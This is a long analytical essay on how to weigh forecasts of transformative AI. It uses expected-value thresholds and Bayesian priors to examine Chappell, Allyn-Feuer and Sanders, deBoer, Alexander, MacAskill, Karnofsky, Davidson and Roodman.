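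A little algebra makes the official's reasoning precise. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costing C would prevent it completely. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the loss is C for certain. If we care only about expected losses, the precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C, which means p > C / L

The threshold, p*, is therefore C / L. If a flood would do £100 million of damage and the sandbags needed to stop it cost £1 million, p* is 1%. If only a £40 million wall would stop it, p* is 40%. A 10% chance of a flood would justify buying the sandbags but not building the wall.

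Most precautions work only some of the time. If a precaution removes a fraction r of the risk, the threshold rises to C / (r × L). Sandbags that stop one flood in ten are worth £1 million only if the chance of a flood is above 10%.

Chappell applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that superintelligence is just a matter of time, since nothing in principle prevents it and we shouldn't assume that politics will. He thinks that, given reasonable uncertainty, we should assign at least a 1% chance to its arriving within five years. He adds that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that even without sudden jumps in ability, people might gradually lose control of their future. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones. He also asks people who dismiss the risk to say whether they think the chance is negligible or think we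 should ignore a non-negligible chance.

His 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, which is higher than the chance of a disaster. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within some period and would then have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, p is 0.1%. With eight billion people alive, that is still eight million expected deaths. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in 10 million, or about 800 expected deaths. He knew of no quantitative modelling based on data that suggested otherwise. He supported some research and precautions but didn't think more were urgent. Grilo and Chappell can agree about how to weigh risks and still disagree about AI, because their probabilities differ so much.

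By contrast, fergusq argued that even a 1% chance wouldn't justify putting more money into AI safety, because companies, universities and some governments already work on it, and nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. In the formula, this means r is close to zero for any extra spending, so even a very large L may not be enough. This is a good objection to particular projects, but it works less well against Chappell's call for investigation, since one purpose of investigating is to find out what would help.

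The objection also assumes that today's systems have little to do with future superintelligence. Mathers asked why anyone would be nearly certain of this when the question is hard and other intelligent people disagree. Suppose fergusq were 90% sure that today's methods are a dead end, and thought that if they aren't, superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving within a decade. The overall chance of superintelligence within a decade would then be at least 2%. To get that figure down to 0.1%, fergusq would have to be 99.5% sure that today's methods are a dead end.

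Yarrow Bouchard, who also replied under Chappell's essay, objected that such forecasts are unfalsifiable. If AGI fails to arrive in the next decade, she pointed out, someone who gave it a 2%, 20% or even 60% chance can still claim to have been right. She also said that research on forecasting can't support such forecasts. How serious this problem is depends on the probability given. A decade without AGI is 2.5 times more probable under a forecast of almost no chance than under a forecast of 60%, so it would count noticeably against the higher forecast. Between forecasts of 2% and 0.002%, the ratio is only 1.02, so a decade without AGI would tell us almost nothing about which was better.

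This is a problem for anyone who wants to base expensive policies on a precise figure. But it affects very low estimates at least as much as high ones, and refusing to name a probability doesn't remove the need to decide. A government that does nothing is acting as though p is below the threshold. For cheap precautions, the government needs to know only whether p is above some small number. For a measure with a threshold of 40%, it needs a much better estimate, which it may be unable to get.

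The rule's worst weakness is that anyone can lower the threshold by describing a bigger disaster. Bouchard asked whether we should also give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, given its 1.2 billion believers and the very large stakes. Mathers answered that AGI contradicts no known physics and that serious organisations are trying to build it. Karnofsky suggests that most people who say their cause has enormous stakes must be wrong, so we should ask whether the claim about AI has better arguments, or more trustworthy people, behind it than the others. Both answers depend on judging p separately, before multiplying it by L.

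The harm from banning AI research would include the loss of every medicine that AI would have helped to discover, so C could be enormous as well.

### Whoever needs more premises has more to prove

A claim that requires several things to be true can't be more probable than the least probable of them. People may therefore want to give the heavier burden of proof to whichever side needs more premises.

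Fisher and Severini place the burden of proof on the transformationalists. They argue that everyone with a view on AI's future must answer three questions, knowingly or not: whether people can build a non-biological intelligence and recognise it, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They don't think science can prove any of the answers. A transformationalist has to argue that machine intelligence is feasible and identifiable, that history works in much the same way over long periods, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. A strong transformationalist must also be certain of all this. Fisher and Severini conclude that the burden is high and that such arguments rest on something closer to faith in technology than to science. They add that the arguments, though difficult, can be made, especially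 in their weaker form.

This describes Kurzweil well, but many forecasts depend on much less. Machines could transform society whether or not anyone recognises them as intelligent. Someone who forecasts the next ten years needn't believe that history has followed one pattern since the Stone Age. Progress doesn't have to be exponential either, since steady progress could lead to the same result later. A weak transformationalist who gives transformative AI a 30% chance by 2050 can admit that any of the premises may well be false.

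Skeptics also rely on premises. Fisher and Severini criticise Modis for fitting S-curves to the whole of history, because this assumes what he is trying to explain. Anyone who confidently predicts no transformative AI this century has to believe that every attempt will fail for about 75 years, whether because of physics, cost or politics. Acemoglu makes a more modest claim that needs fewer premises. According to Fisher and Severini, he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's effects, and expressed doubt about longer forecasts. His estimate therefore doesn't show that transformative AI won't arrive by, say, 2060.

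Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make a much more detailed version of the argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They estimate the probability of each of ten steps, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They entered the paper in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' probabilities for such AI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to require AI in large-scale use by 2043.

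| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
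| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The step on the cost of running AGI lowers the total probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and thought there was an 80% chance that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that amount. They also estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. Combining these uncertainties, they gave this step a probability of 16%. Someone who thinks AGI needs far less computation than a brain will disagree with them mostly about this step.

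If each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, such multiplication doesn't treat the steps as independent, although people sometimes object that it does. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but success at one raises the chance of the other to 90%. The chance of both is then 45%, rather than the 25% it would be if they were independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this dependence. They assumed, for example, that in a world on its way to transformative AGI, people would build chip factories and power plants far faster than they do today, and the risk of war would be higher.

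It's hard to do this consistently, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried about war partly because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. But an earlier step already assumes that chip production has grown massively. If it has, war evidently hasn't stopped that growth, so the chance of avoiding derailment by war should be much higher than 70%. The calculation makes sense if the 46% for chips and electricity is the chance of enough growth in a world without derailments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that the order of these steps could matter and leave readers to try other orders.

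Some of the steps are necessary only because the contest set such a demanding standard. AI that automated scientific research could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense without robots good enough to do most physical jobs. It might also be worth running at far more than $25 an hour if it did the work of a leading scientist. Removing the robotics step raises the overall probability from 0.4% to about 0.7%. Also raising the cost step from 16% to 60% brings it to 2.5%, which is still far below the judges' range.

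A more general difficulty is that small differences in the estimates build up over ten steps. The geometric mean of the estimates in the table is about 58%. If each step had a 79% chance instead, the total would be 10%, or 25 times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but they think theirs is fair because they chose general steps that don't depend on a particular design for AGI.

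We can also divide the skeptic's forecast into steps. If each of the 20 years after 2023 had a 95% chance of passing without transformative AGI, the chance of all 20 passing without it would be only 36%. For the chance of AGI over the whole period to be as low as 0.4%, the yearly chance must average about one in 5,000. Neither way of dividing up the future is neutral, so the number of premises can't settle who has more to prove. That depends on how probable the premises are together, and whether the forecast could come true without some of them.

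### Believing, asserting and acting

Much of the disagreement over the burden of proof arises because people want to use the same forecast for different purposes. Suppose one person starts with a 1% prior for transformative AI by some date and another starts with 10%. We can use the odds form of Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence must be before each of them uses the forecast for a given purpose. The 95% standard for a confident assertion is only illustrative.

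| What the person wants to do | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed from a 1% prior | Likelihood ratio needed from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a precaution that costs 1% of the possible loss | 1% | none | none |
| Take a precaution that costs 40% of the possible loss | 40% | 66 | 6 |
| Believe that it will probably happen | just over 50% | 99 | 9 |
| Say confidently that it will happen | 95% | 1,881 | 171 |

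In the precaution rows, transformative AI would certainly cause the loss, and the precaution would certainly prevent it. More realistic assumptions would raise both thresholds.

Both people can support the cheap precaution without further evidence, although the one with the 1% prior only just breaks even. Neither has enough evidence to say that transformative AI is coming. An executive who announces it as a fact therefore needs far stronger evidence than an official who wants to fund some research in case it happens.

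A confident denial also needs evidence. To lower the chance of transformative AI by a given date from 1% to 0.1%, a skeptic needs evidence that is about ten times as likely to appear if the technology doesn't arrive by then as if it does. Finding faults in other people's forecasts may not be enough, because people could easily make bad arguments for AGI by 2035 whether or not it arrives by then.

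Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 but still consider AGI a potential existential threat worth worrying about today. The wording of warnings also matters. In a comment on Chappell's essay, fergusq criticised the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for writing of "impending risk" while admitting that the evidence was limited. The report argued that policymakers may have to act early because waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. That may be a good reason to prepare, but "impending" suggests that the danger is on its way, and that claim needs more evidence than a decision to prepare does.

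Mathers's position shows how these standards can lead to different conclusions. He strongly agrees that AGI probably won't arrive within ten years, and he gives his own money to animal welfare rather than AI safety. But he thinks society should spend something in case he is wrong.

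## Starting probabilities from human history and the age of AI research

The starting probabilities of 1% and 10% in that comparison were only examples. To estimate a real one without arguing about the details of present AI systems, people have looked at how often human history has produced a change this large and how long researchers have tried to build AI without success. Their estimates range from about 30% to one in a hundred million, mostly because they were answering different questions.

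### One lifetime out of 300,000 years

*The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), by the essayist Freddie deBoer, gives a reason to doubt anyone who says that AI is about to cause the greatest revolution in history. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes that they will last another 50,000. Someone who lives to 100 will see one three-thousandth of that span, or 0.033%. (DeBoer wrote 0.33%, an error that makes his case look ten times weaker.) He thinks it very unlikely that the most important period in human history overlaps with so short a time. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth had a special place in the universe, and deBoer wants writers on AI to be equally modest about their place in time. He allows that somebody could live in a special period, but he calls this an extraordinary claim and says that people are prone to make it because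 they want to feel important.

His calculation works for events that are equally likely in every year. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (Scott Alexander, 2024) gives the example of asteroid strikes, where the chance that the largest in human history happens during a given lifetime is about 0.03%. But nobody could have invented a nuclear weapon in 184,500 BC, so Alexander asks what each kind of event depends on. The chance that history's greatest playwright is alive today should depend on how many people are alive today, which is about 7% of all humans who have ever lived. DeBoer mentions the 7% himself to show that the present is less crowded than people think, but it is about 200 times his headline figure.

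The chance that the most important invention so far arrives in your lifetime should depend on how much of all technical progress happens in your lifetime. One way to measure progress is by the absolute increase in world output, which has risen from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion since deBoer was born, so two thirds of the increase belongs to his lifetime. By that measure, though, a slightly better tractor could count for more than the invention of farming, because it adds more bushels to a huge harvest. Alexander prefers to count proportional growth, which gives every doubling the same weight and puts about 20% of progress within deBoer's lifetime. A similar calculation with productivity gives about 15%, the figure Alexander settles on. He estimated the productivity numbers by eye, and he thinks different ways of defining a lifetime could change his results by a factor of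 two or three.

DeBoer anticipated an argument from technical progress and replied that progress slowed sharply about fifty years ago, and that electricity, sanitation and the germ theory of disease did far more for people than the iPhone has. He may well be right, but the productivity figures already include the slowdown, and it lowers Alexander's estimate from 20% to 15%, which is still hundreds of times higher than 0.033%.

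Alexander, however, asks about the most important invention so far, while deBoer asked about the most important period in all of human history, including the future. If the future holds nine times as much progress as the past, the share that falls within one present lifetime drops from 15% to 1.5%. Alexander's question is more useful for transformative AI, because a development can be transformative even if something larger might come later, as the industrial revolution was.

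### Whether 15% can become 30%

To get from inventions to transformative AI, Alexander uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of the singularity as an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. History contains two such changes, so Alexander doubles his 15% and gets about a 30% chance of another in our lifetimes.

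Doubling 15% to get 30% is nearly right as arithmetic. If two events each have an independent 15% chance of falling within a lifetime, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85², or 28%. But we already know that both revolutions began before anyone now living was born, so a forecast needs the rate at which new ones arrive. Two revolutions in all the progress so far means an average of 0.3 revolutions in a stretch of progress 15% as long. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%, which is still close to 30%.

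The rate is uncertain because it comes from only two events. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which would put the chance anywhere between 4% and 66%. The estimate also depends on the yardstick. The same method would give 13% if revolutions depended on the number of people alive, and 0.07% if they were equally likely in every year. Technical progress seems the best yardstick for technical revolutions, but even then 30% is only a rough central guess.

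Alexander checks the 30% estimate by noting that the industrial revolution was three or four lifetimes ago, about what we would expect if each lifetime had a 30% chance. The gap before that was more than a hundred lifetimes. Progress was far slower then, so the longer gap doesn't contradict the estimate, but it means the check relies on a single interval.

His figure also covers revolutions of any kind, so someone who thinks AI would cause only half of them should start at about 15%.

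### The hinge of history

A similar but more rigorous argument than DeBoer's comes from philosophy. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries would decide whether humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that this claim, when made precise enough to test, is probably false.

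MacAskill measures people's influence by how much good they can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly, rather than investing it for later. He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend now or save. At a 5% return, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so only something special about the present would justify spending it now. He tests the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, say the top million out of an astronomical number.

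MacAskill starts by treating each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. A random person in Scotland, for example, has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its 100 funniest inhabitants. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a random person has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that to one in ten requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches conventional statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3, and he doubts that informal arguments about superintelligence can be millions of times stronger.

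He also finds the claim suspicious. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, most likely nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if you conclude that you live at the hinge of history, you have most likely made a mistake. Suppose that 1% of people wrongly conclude this about themselves, and that everyone who really is in the top million concludes it correctly. With a prior of one in 100 million, only about one in a million of the people who believe it would be right. People have believed it before, including Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

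We aren't in the position of a random draw, though, because we know roughly where we are in the sequence. We live on a single planet and in a period of very fast growth. MacAskill calculates that if the economy grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be a brief episode. It would make sense for the most influential people to live during it, since that is when people invent the technologies that matter most. He concedes that if there is even a 10% chance of this, we should give at least a 10% chance to living in the most influential 10,000 years. (Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, proposed building an advantage for early people into the prior itself. MacAskill rejects this partly because such a prior would have predicted that the most influential people were already dead.)

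This concession greatly weakens the original argument. If there is a 10% chance that the decisive century is among the next hundred, and each of those is equally likely, then each has a one in 1,000 chance. Karnofsky reaches the same figure. He first counts centuries as deBoer might, assuming that between 500 and 50,000 have passed, depending on what counts as human, and that as many lie ahead. That gives any one century a chance of between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below one in 10 million. But human civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and already has computers and spacecraft. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a one in 1,000 chance of being decisive.

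Karnofsky puts the probability that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%, and admits that this is about 100 times higher than his starting point. To justify that increase, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio between 176 and 428. That is strong evidence, but the ratio is far below 10 million. Part of the remaining difference arises because MacAskill counts people and Karnofsky counts centuries, and most people alive in the most important century would have very little influence over it.

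MacAskill also argues, without relying on the prior, that if knowledge keeps growing, our successors will be better placed to do good than we are. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and didn't know that an asteroid might wipe out humanity, so they would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. The argument works as long as the important decisions can wait. If transformative AI arrives in 2060, people in 2200 will know much more about how to handle it, but they will be too late. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and says that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways.

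These arguments concern whether our time is the *most* important, and transformative AI could arrive without making it so. Suppose that by 2070 AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nine equally large changes follow over later centuries. The forecast of transformative AI this century would be correct, but this century would have no better claim to be the most important than any other century with a change that large. The most important time could even be in the past, such as the Cold War, if that was when people settled who would build AI and how. AI might speed up invention so much that many of the later changes would also happen this century, but that is an additional claim about what AI does after it arrives.

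MacAskill's tiny prior is therefore a serious objection to the claim that AI will settle the whole future of the universe, which is the view he had in mind, but not to the weaker prediction that transformative AI will arrive by 2100. Roman Yampolskiy took on a heavier burden of proof than he needed to when he called human-level AI the most impactful event in human history.

### Copernicus and the empty sky

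*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* (2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, applies Copernicus's lesson to space instead of time. Its title sets Copernicus against Scott Alexander, who puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a steady trend to stop. According to the post, if AI keeps improving, it will eventually use so much energy that it visibly changes stars. If that can happen here, it should already have happened around some of the many other stars, but astronomers have seen no sign of this. So either humanity is unique or the trend stops, perhaps before energy use grows by another factor of 100,000 to 10 million.

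Readers pointed out that we would also see an empty sky if technological civilisations were extremely rare, in which case it isn't evidence about AI. Even if the argument succeeds, the limit is too far away to matter here. Energy use could grow a thousandfold, far more than it has since the industrial revolution, without coming near it, which leaves room for AI to transform the world several times over.

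### Laplace's rule

DeBoer and MacAskill both leave out an obvious source of evidence, the attempts to build AGI since the 1950s. Davidson (2021) uses this history in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy. By AGI he means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what they should have expected in 2021.

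The classic method for such problems comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past n days. Laplace assumed that there was some fixed but unknown chance of sunrise each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. His rule of succession follows:

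chance of another sunrise = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

It's as if the person had started by counting two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. After three real sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

Each year of AGI research counts as a trial, and all 64 trials by the end of 2020 had failed. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance of at least one success from 2021 through 2036.

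Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the rule starts out absurdly optimistic. It would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

His solution is to keep Laplace's method but choose a more sensible chance for the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, and n trials have since failed, then

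chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n)

To find the chance over the next m trials, multiply together the chances that each one fails. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

chance of at least one success in m trials = m / (N + n + m − 1)

With Laplace's first-trial chance of 1/2, N is 2, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or 20%. Davidson's central estimate of 1/300 for the first year gives 16/379, or 4.2%. If AGI on his definition hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures with ten years left. The chance by 2036 will then be 10/379, or 2.6%, mostly because less time remains.

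His full formula divides n by another number, which controls how quickly failures change one's mind. He sets it to 1, and halving it lowers the 4.2% only to 3.6%. The first-trial chance matters much more, and he had to estimate it by comparing AGI with other things that people have tried to achieve:

| Comparison | What Davidson assumed | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 25% succeed within 100 years, or, more optimistically, 50% within 50 years | 1/300, or 1/50 |
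| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Of ten such technologies, less than half of one arrives per decade on average | Below 1/100 |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | There have been two, and the chance of another rises with technical progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve them at the rate seen in the past | About 1/170 |

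Davidson considers the comparison with ambitious technologies the most relevant. His 11 examples of such technologies and scientific advances took a median of 75 years. All of them succeeded, and he tried to correct for that with his cautious estimate. The data on mathematical conjectures are better, but building AGI probably isn't much like proving a theorem. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

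The figure of 1/130 is based on the same two revolutions that Alexander used, and both estimates give more weight to periods of faster progress. A yearly chance of 1/130 amounts to a 27% chance over 40 years, roughly the part of deBoer's life that Alexander was measuring. This supports the arithmetic behind Alexander's 30%, but it isn't independent evidence for his estimate because the two share the same events and weighting.

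### How much the failures so far count against AGI

In this framework, it matters little that researchers have promised AGI for decades without delivering it, a point people often raise. With a first-trial chance of 1/300, 64 failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, because someone who expected a long search would also have expected many failures along the way. Davidson concludes that anyone whose estimate for 2036 is much below 5% must have expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. That could be a reasonable view, but it needs support from something other than the failures.

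A skeptic might count thousands of years of failure, since people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. If the count starts in 5000 BC and every year has equal weight, the chance of success by 2036 falls to 0.22%. But weighting ancient and modern years equally is the same mistake deBoer makes. When Davidson weights each year by the technical progress made in it, the 7,000 years before 1956 count for only about 139 modern years, and the estimate rises to 3.1%.

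Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains the model as a series of trials with a constant chance of success, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. When the explanation also appeared on LessWrong as *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader called the method useless and thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone to give it a probability that governs all later trials.

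Research doesn't work like tossing a coin, since researchers in 1957 had essentially no chance of building AGI and were laying foundations for later work. Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The chance of success starts much lower in these models, but after a few decades it comes within a factor of two of the simple version, because someone who knows nothing about the details can't tell how many steps remain. We can also drop the trials and treat the method as a very spread-out guess about how long the search will take, with even odds of success within 299 years. The reader's complaint still applies to that guess, because nobody has good evidence for 299 years over 100 or 3,000.

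A comment under *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an argument for much earlier dates. Suppose that the number of people in a position to ask when AGI will arrive keeps doubling until it arrives. About half of all the people who ever ask will then live within one doubling of its arrival, so anyone who asks should expect AGI fairly soon. This resembles the Doomsday argument, which uses the same reasoning to predict human extinction. A known objection, from philosophers including MacAskill, is that your own existence is evidence for theories on which more people exist. A late arrival means more people who ask, so on this view being one of them is evidence for a late date, which cancels the argument. The dispute is far from settled, and it seems unwise to let a forecast depend on it.

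### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because a year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tries treating each 1% increase in the total research done to date as one trial. This assumes that going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years of total work is as likely to produce AGI as going from 100,000 to 200,000, which allows for ideas getting harder to find.

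This adjustment matters only because AI research has grown faster than research in general. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as the normal growth rate, based on American research since 1930. For AI he uses about 11%, the growth in peer-reviewed papers over two decades. At those rates, one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 failed years become about 159 and the next 16 become about 40, so the formula gives 40/498, or 8%.

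The estimate rises even though the failures and the future attempts have grown by the same factor, because the 300 in the formula, which expresses the initial doubt, hasn't grown. The more research there has been and will be, the less that doubt matters. But if research has always grown at the same rate, the estimate can't exceed 20%, however high the rate is, because the years from 2021 to 2036 are only a fifth of the 80 years between 1956 and 2036. If AI research grows by only 3% a year, the lowest figure Davidson found, the estimate drops to 3.2%, below the one for calendar years.

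He does something similar with computation, counting each 1% increase in the amount used to train the largest AI system. Between 1956 and 2020, spending on the largest system rose from one dollar to about $4.6 million, the cost of training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, while the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude. Together, these changes increased the computation used by nearly 18 orders of magnitude in 64 years. For the period to 2036, Davidson assumes that prices will fall another hundredfold and that the most expensive training run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. With his central choices for the other inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% in the cheaper case and 13% in the more expensive one.

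The $100 million estimate for 2036 now looks much too low, given how much the largest technology companies already spend on AI. Davidson's final figure for this method is 15%, higher than either case, mainly because he gives half the weight to the view that the search began around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. On that view, the earlier failures are weak evidence, since nobody then had the hardware to succeed.

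Whether computation deserves this much weight depends on what is holding AGI back. If the main obstacle is hardware, the enormous growth in computation means that researchers are exploring new possibilities very quickly, but if it is a missing idea, bigger computers may only improve systems built on the wrong approach. Davidson leaves the question open, giving 30% of the initial weight to each of the three ways of counting and the last 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

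Davidson deliberately left the capabilities of AI systems out of these figures. He thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. Someone who knows what later systems can do might want to raise them instead.

### How much evidence each starting point requires

These starting points impose very different burdens of proof:

| Starting point | Event | Period | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
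|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Any revolution as large as farming or industry | A lifetime | 30% | 2.3 |
| Davidson | AGI | 2021 to 2100 | 20% | 4 |
| Davidson | AGI | 2021 to 2036 | 8% | 11.5 |
| Davidson, calendar years only | AGI | 2021 to 2036 | 4.2% | 23 |
| Karnofsky | This is the decisive century for a galaxy-wide civilisation | One century | 0.1% | 999 |
| DeBoer | One's life overlaps with the most important period in human history | A lifetime of 100 years | 0.033% | 2,999 |
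| MacAskill | One is among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | All of the future | 0.000001% | About 100 million |

Skeptics and enthusiasts can't simply pick the row that suits them, because the rows measure different things. The 0.1% applies to a claim about the most important century, which someone forecasting AGI by 2036 may not have made. The 30% includes revolutions that have nothing to do with AI and covers a period more than twice as long as that forecast. An average of 0.3 revolutions in about 40 years is 0.12 in 16 years, which gives an 11% chance of at least one. If AI would cause half of them, the chance of an AI revolution is about 6%. This is close to Davidson's 8%, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement may be luck.

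AGI and transformative AI are also different events. Karnofsky notes that transformative AI could be more probable than AGI, since something narrower might be enough. But AGI might exist for some years before it changed much outside the laboratory.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.5 or even 999 can be easy to find. Alexander puts the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles at 0.05%, but anyone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward can be almost certain they were born there. Forecasters can't observe 2036 directly, so they have to build up their ratio from weaker evidence.

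Anyone who starts from Davidson's 8% also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. That figure already includes rapid growth in AI research and computation up to 2036, so companies' heavy spending on computers is a reason to raise it only if the spending is even higher than he assumed. His prior leaves out how much the systems can do as a result of this growth.

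## Economic history and growth models

People who find forecasts of transformative AI too wild often have economic growth in mind. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. He calls growth of 30% a year "explosive", because the economy would then double every two or three years. AI could be transformative without causing explosive growth, but the claim that it will cause such growth is the easiest to test against economic history.

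### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Karnofsky describes a skeptic's argument based on economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, while PASTA might imply growth of 100% a year or more. The skeptic reasons that if AI were about to change everything, it should already be creating enough new products and companies to speed up growth in the United States, but growth in the richest countries has been stagnating. Karnofsky finds this reasonable and says it makes him especially skeptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

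American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only big interruption. Under Lindy's Law, a trend that old has about a two-thirds chance of lasting until 2100. The remaining one-third chance includes both a slowdown and a speed-up, so on this evidence alone explosive growth looks unlikely but not absurd.

Over the longer record, growth has accelerated. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson reports that world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Someone in 1400 who ruled out 3% growth because nobody had seen it would have been wrong, which is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth just because it is unprecedented.

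The historical trend is a much weaker reason to expect 30% growth soon. The first tenfold increase in growth took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the time had shrunk by the same factor again, the third would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% before 1950. The simplest extrapolation of the trend has therefore already failed.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a more careful curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise as the economy gets bigger, and random shocks push output above or below its expected path. When he simulated the future, output went to infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman takes the result as a sign that the model would stop being accurate before then. According to Davidson,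 the median for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky's summary gives "2043-2065", which leaves out the part of that range before the median.

The ancient figures are rough. The one for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by $400 each, the estimated cost of bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the series mainly tracks population for most of its length.

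Roodman also tested how well his model would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. All four observations since 1990 were surprisingly low. The model therefore fails to predict both the industrial revolution and the slow, steady growth of recent decades, and the second failure matters more for forecasting the next few decades. Roodman says we should read the projection loosely, as making an upswing in the next century somewhat more plausible.

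He mentions an earlier curve that failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

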